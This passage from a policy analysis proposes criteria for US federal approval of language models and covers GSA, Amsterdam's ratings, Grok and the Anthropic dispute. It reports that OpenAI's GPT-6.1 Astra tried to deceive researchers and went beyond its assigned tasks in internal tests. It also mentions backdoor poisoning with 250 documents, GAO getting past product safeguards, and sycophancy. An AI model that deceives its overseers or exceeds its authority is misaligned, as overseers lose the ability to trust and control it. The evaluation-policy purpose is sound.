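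The method, called importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could measure a failure rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, and also worked for sycophancy and invented facts. However, it requires access to a model's activations and exact probabilities, so the vendor of a closed model would have to run the test itself or give a government tester that access.

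Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording therefore predicts the failure rate of another poorly, though estimates for a whole set of requests did predict the average and worst results on new ones. GSA could base its verdict on many different requests and save repeated sampling for the few subjects where one failure would be disastrous.

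### Amsterdam's ratings

The City of Amsterdam chose what to measure in language models by asking its own staff. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the city set up a board of nine employees, including AI project managers, policymakers, a diversity officer and a sustainability officer. Seven of them rated ten possible values, and inclusion and factuality scored highest. In a later discussion, board members said they could accept a model that failed to answer as long as it was honest about its limits, so the team added honesty as a separate measure.

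The researchers also interviewed 18 staff and surveyed 429 users of the city's chatbot. The users cared most about quality and factuality, and much less than the board did about inclusion and sustainability. A federal body that consulted only specialists could similarly misjudge its workforce's priorities, although users can't always see risks to other people.

The team rated more than 30 models in Dutch on factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. The city publishes the ratings side by side, without a total score or pass mark. Interviewees said that raw scores would tempt them to pick whichever model scored highest, so the public overview rates factuality and honesty from 1 to 5.

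GPT-5's results show why a total would have been misleading. The honesty test has 530 prompts that a model can't or shouldn't answer directly, for example because they contain a false premise or leave out something essential. GPT-5 acknowledged the problem 14 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 got a 4 for factuality, which no model beat, and a 1 for honesty. Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model, got a 2 and a 3. Both average 2.5, yet an official would need to use them quite differently: GPT-5 is more often right, while Apertus is more likely to admit that it can't help. (The team turned reasoning down as far as each model allowed, which may have hurt GPT-5.)

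Samson and colleagues describe the overview as a tool for drawing up a shortlist, and recommend testing a model on the actual task and consulting specialists before deciding. The board also gave lower priority to political bias and harmful language, so the first version omits both. A US body could not do the same, because an executive order requires neutrality and GSA's main finding about Grok was harmful compliance. It could still follow the city in settling its values before seeing any scores.

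### OpenAI's release bar

Developers set their own pass marks and sometimes withhold models that miss them. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not quite meet its bar for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

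In effect, OpenAI applied a separate minimum for conduct, since it did not let greater ability make up for worse behavior. Anthropic had made the opposite choice with Mythos 5, when it accepted a slightly lower alignment score for a more usable model. A fixed minimum and enough trials would have given Anthropic a firmer basis for that decision, though it might still have made the same one.

For a federal buyer, OpenAI's decision is good evidence that the company has a release standard but poor evidence of how strict it is. A developer can also change its standard when a competitor releases a better model. Neither company designed its standard around federal work, so a model could meet it and still misread procurement rules. An agency could reasonably ask every vendor for its release thresholds, the model's scores against them and any exceptions the vendor made.

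### Who tests, who pays and who sees the results

The government has already seen problems with assessments that vendors pay for. It relies on supposedly independent assessors to check cloud companies' security claims, but the companies pay those assessors. In the ProPublica article *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) identifies this as a conflict of interest. An assessor that fails a client risks losing the next contract to a more lenient assessor.

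If vendors pay for the assessment, taxpayers don't have to cover the cost of approving a commercial product. Vendors could pay into a common fund from which the government pays an assessor it chooses, so that a vendor would have no way to reward a favourable result.

A second conflict arises when one office both writes the standard and decides who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for this. The order set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The article proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors because they don't depend on AI developers for money. Using them would add time and cost, but the article argues this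 is manageable because they already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts.

The order concerns national security, but GSA has a similar conflict in ordinary purchasing. It negotiates the price, writes the safety guidelines, tests the model and decides whether to put it on USAi. NIST could write the criteria and a research centre could run the tests, which would leave GSA to buy whatever passed. The centres would not be fully independent, because federal agencies fund them. If the White House wanted a model approved, as it wanted Grok back on sale in 2025, a centre might feel pressure from the agency that sponsors it. GAO, which works for Congress, could repeat a sample of the tests.

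Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told DefenseScoop that independent assessment had "always been an existing core requirement" for military and safety-critical systems. She said the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with four AI companies allowed much less time than proper testing normally takes, and noted that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office. Khlaaf accepts that some experiments and research projects may not need such checks. Her standard would be excessive for a chatbot that summarises meetings, but not for one that helps decide benefits.

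Publishing the results would make pressure on assessors easier to spot. If GSA published its minimums and each model's scores, anyone could see when it had approved a model that fell short. It should also publish the number of trials and the configuration it tested, but keep the questions private. There is a real risk that published failure rates would show attackers which model to choose, but attackers can already test the consumer versions, while a small agency has few other ways to learn how often a model fails.

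### The case for speed and the case for suspension

GSA officials argue for wide, quick access because it gives agencies more choice and lowers prices. Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, invited more AI companies to join OneGov to "expand choice, increase competition, and deliver value for taxpayers". GSA puts the savings from OneGov at nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees.

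If approval is delayed, staff without an approved tool may use personal accounts, and an approved list with only one vendor would soon become expensive. But the $1.4 billion figure measures savings on price, not whether the tools did useful work or gave answers staff could rely on.

Cheap introductory offers also make a hasty approval harder to reverse once agencies have built their work around the model. Dudley compares these offers with Microsoft's "free" security upgrade for the government in the early 2020s and concludes that such offers are never really free. She also notes that the Obama administration promoted cloud computing in nearly the same language that officials now use for AI. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that agencies are already struggling with their dependence on promotional prices as the first deals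 end. The new deals charge by usage, which the analyst firm Gartner says makes costs hard to predict.

According to Will, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to GSA's revised AI clause, partly because it might exclude open-source AI. Criteria based on behaviour need not exclude open models, because a contractor could submit one in the configuration it plans to supply, and it would face the same tests as a closed model.

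In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen calls for the government to stop using Grok until it has passed a full review. He wrote it after Grok generated sexualised images of women and children without consent, which led to investigations in several countries and by the attorneys general of California and Arizona. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors, and X and xAI said they had added safeguards. Branch replies that independent tests found the problem only partly fixed. He argues that approval can't be permanent when models keep changing, and that a suspension is ordinary risk management that requires no new law or finding of guilt.

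Branch also answers the objection that suspension would harm American innovation. He argues that the issue is one product's record, not whether the country should lead in AI. This seems right, since agencies can use other American models in the meantime. Others may call suspension censorship of a company aligned with conservatives. He responds that agencies judge risk and reliability when they buy products, not viewpoints. That is true only if officials apply the same test to every vendor, which they have not always done.

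The third objection is that all models have flaws, so singling out Grok is unfair. Branch writes that "governance is not comparative in that sense", meaning that other models' faults don't excuse Grok's. He is right that they don't make Grok safe, but an official still needs to know which failures are serious enough for suspension, and comparing models is one of the few sensible ways to set that threshold. If GSA published the threshold in advance, it could suspend Grok for crossing it without singling it out.

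### The removal of Anthropic

GSA has already removed one vendor, Anthropic, from both USAi and its main purchasing catalogue, but for reasons unrelated to any published test. It announced the removal on 27 February 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Journal revealed GSA's internal report on Grok the same day. GSA had kept Grok off USAi largely because of safety concerns, but continued to sell it.

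The dispute was about terms of use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a federal appeals court's later account. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March.

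Anthropic said that talks broke down over safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while Trump called the company's stand an attempt to "strong-arm" the government. GSA Administrator Edward Forst said the agency rejected "attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security" and wanted partners "who fit the bill". The announcement didn't mention any fault in Claude's answers.

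On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, paused the ban. GSA (2026) then withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic's models to the catalogue and its own chatbot. In August, Lin issued a final ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process. *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (Alder, 2026) reports that she called the measures "illegal and baseless" but accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor. She gave weight to the government's continuing interest in Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon itself had kept pursuing work with the company.

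The Pentagon won a separate case under a different law on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that it could exclude Claude from its systems. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned several rulings of this kind since 2018.

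Outside the Pentagon, the government has resumed buying Claude and is buying more of it. GSA signed the current 40 per cent discount deal on 27 October. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that use in federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year. The administration was divided even before the deal. *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (Alder, 2026) reports that in early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while the Pentagon's Emil Michael said the company was still a supply chain risk.

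A vendor's terms are a legitimate concern in the dispute because they affect whether its model suits a particular customer, and a department that needs a use the vendor forbids should buy something else. But few civilian agencies need to direct weapons, so a ban on that use is a weak reason to remove a model from general federal use. The fear that a vendor might secretly alter its model is also reasonable, but it applies to every vendor, including xAI after the events of July 2025. The fair response is to require fixed versions and notice of changes from all vendors.

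### A proposed set of criteria

The criteria below are a synthesis of the evidence, and no federal agency has adopted them. A model would have to meet every minimum, and a strong result on one criterion would not make up for failing another. The pass marks are judgements, so an approving body should test them on several current models before making them binding.

| What the model must do | Test and pass mark | Evidence behind it |
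|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmful requests | 3,000 varied requests in the weakest configuration on sale, with at most 20 carried out. Another 3,000 on weapons of mass harm, with none carried out | GSA's finding on unguarded Grok; SplxAI's scores with and without a system prompt |
| Withstand a persistent attacker | Covert attempts by specialists on the finished product, lasting up to 24 working hours each. Publish the time to failure, with no pass mark yet | GAO got past all four products in under 12 hours |
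| Help with legitimate work | 1,000 harmless requests that sound alarming, with at most 5% refused | A model that refuses everything would pass the tests above |
| Hold firm without being stubborn | Abandons at most 5% of correct answers after a bare objection, and corrects at least 80% of errors when shown evidence. Gives the same advice to users with opposite opinions | Ma and colleagues found that training against sycophancy could make models stubborn |
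| Admit ignorance | 500 questions on federal manuals that don't contain the answer, with at most 10% answered anyway | GPT-5's honesty score in Amsterdam; Artificial Analysis's guessing rates |
| Be accurate on settled facts and even-handed on disputed values | Separate question sets, put by users of both parties. No political tilt larger than chance would explain | Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' answers shifted with the user's politics |
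| Resist false material | Search results with planted false pages. Training data records open to an independent examiner | Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents |
| Stay within its authority, if it is an agent | Whole tasks, each run several times, including impossible ones and ones with planted instructions. Separate approval from the chatbot | Anthropic's models did serious harm in 12% to 82% of security exercises |

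The criterion on false material is the weakest, because neither planted pages nor data records would reliably reveal a hidden trigger. Agencies should therefore limit what even an approved model can do without a person's consent.

The attack test has no pass mark because GAO tested each product only once, which is too little evidence to set one. After two or three rounds of published times, an approving body could set a minimum that the better products already meet.

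Someone other than the vendor or GSA's sales staff should run the tests, and GSA should publish the scores before a model goes on sale to every agency. An agency could run a small pilot of a new vendor's model during testing, as long as the pilot has a fixed end date and does not influence decisions about people's rights or money.

Each approval should name the model version and how it is supplied, and expire after a year. A new version would go through a shorter set of tests before agencies switched to it. If there were credible evidence that an approved model had fallen below a minimum, GSA would retest it within two weeks and suspend it if it failed, regardless of vendor. The agency that needed a disputed use would handle any disagreement over terms of use, and could buy a different model without other agencies losing access to the first.
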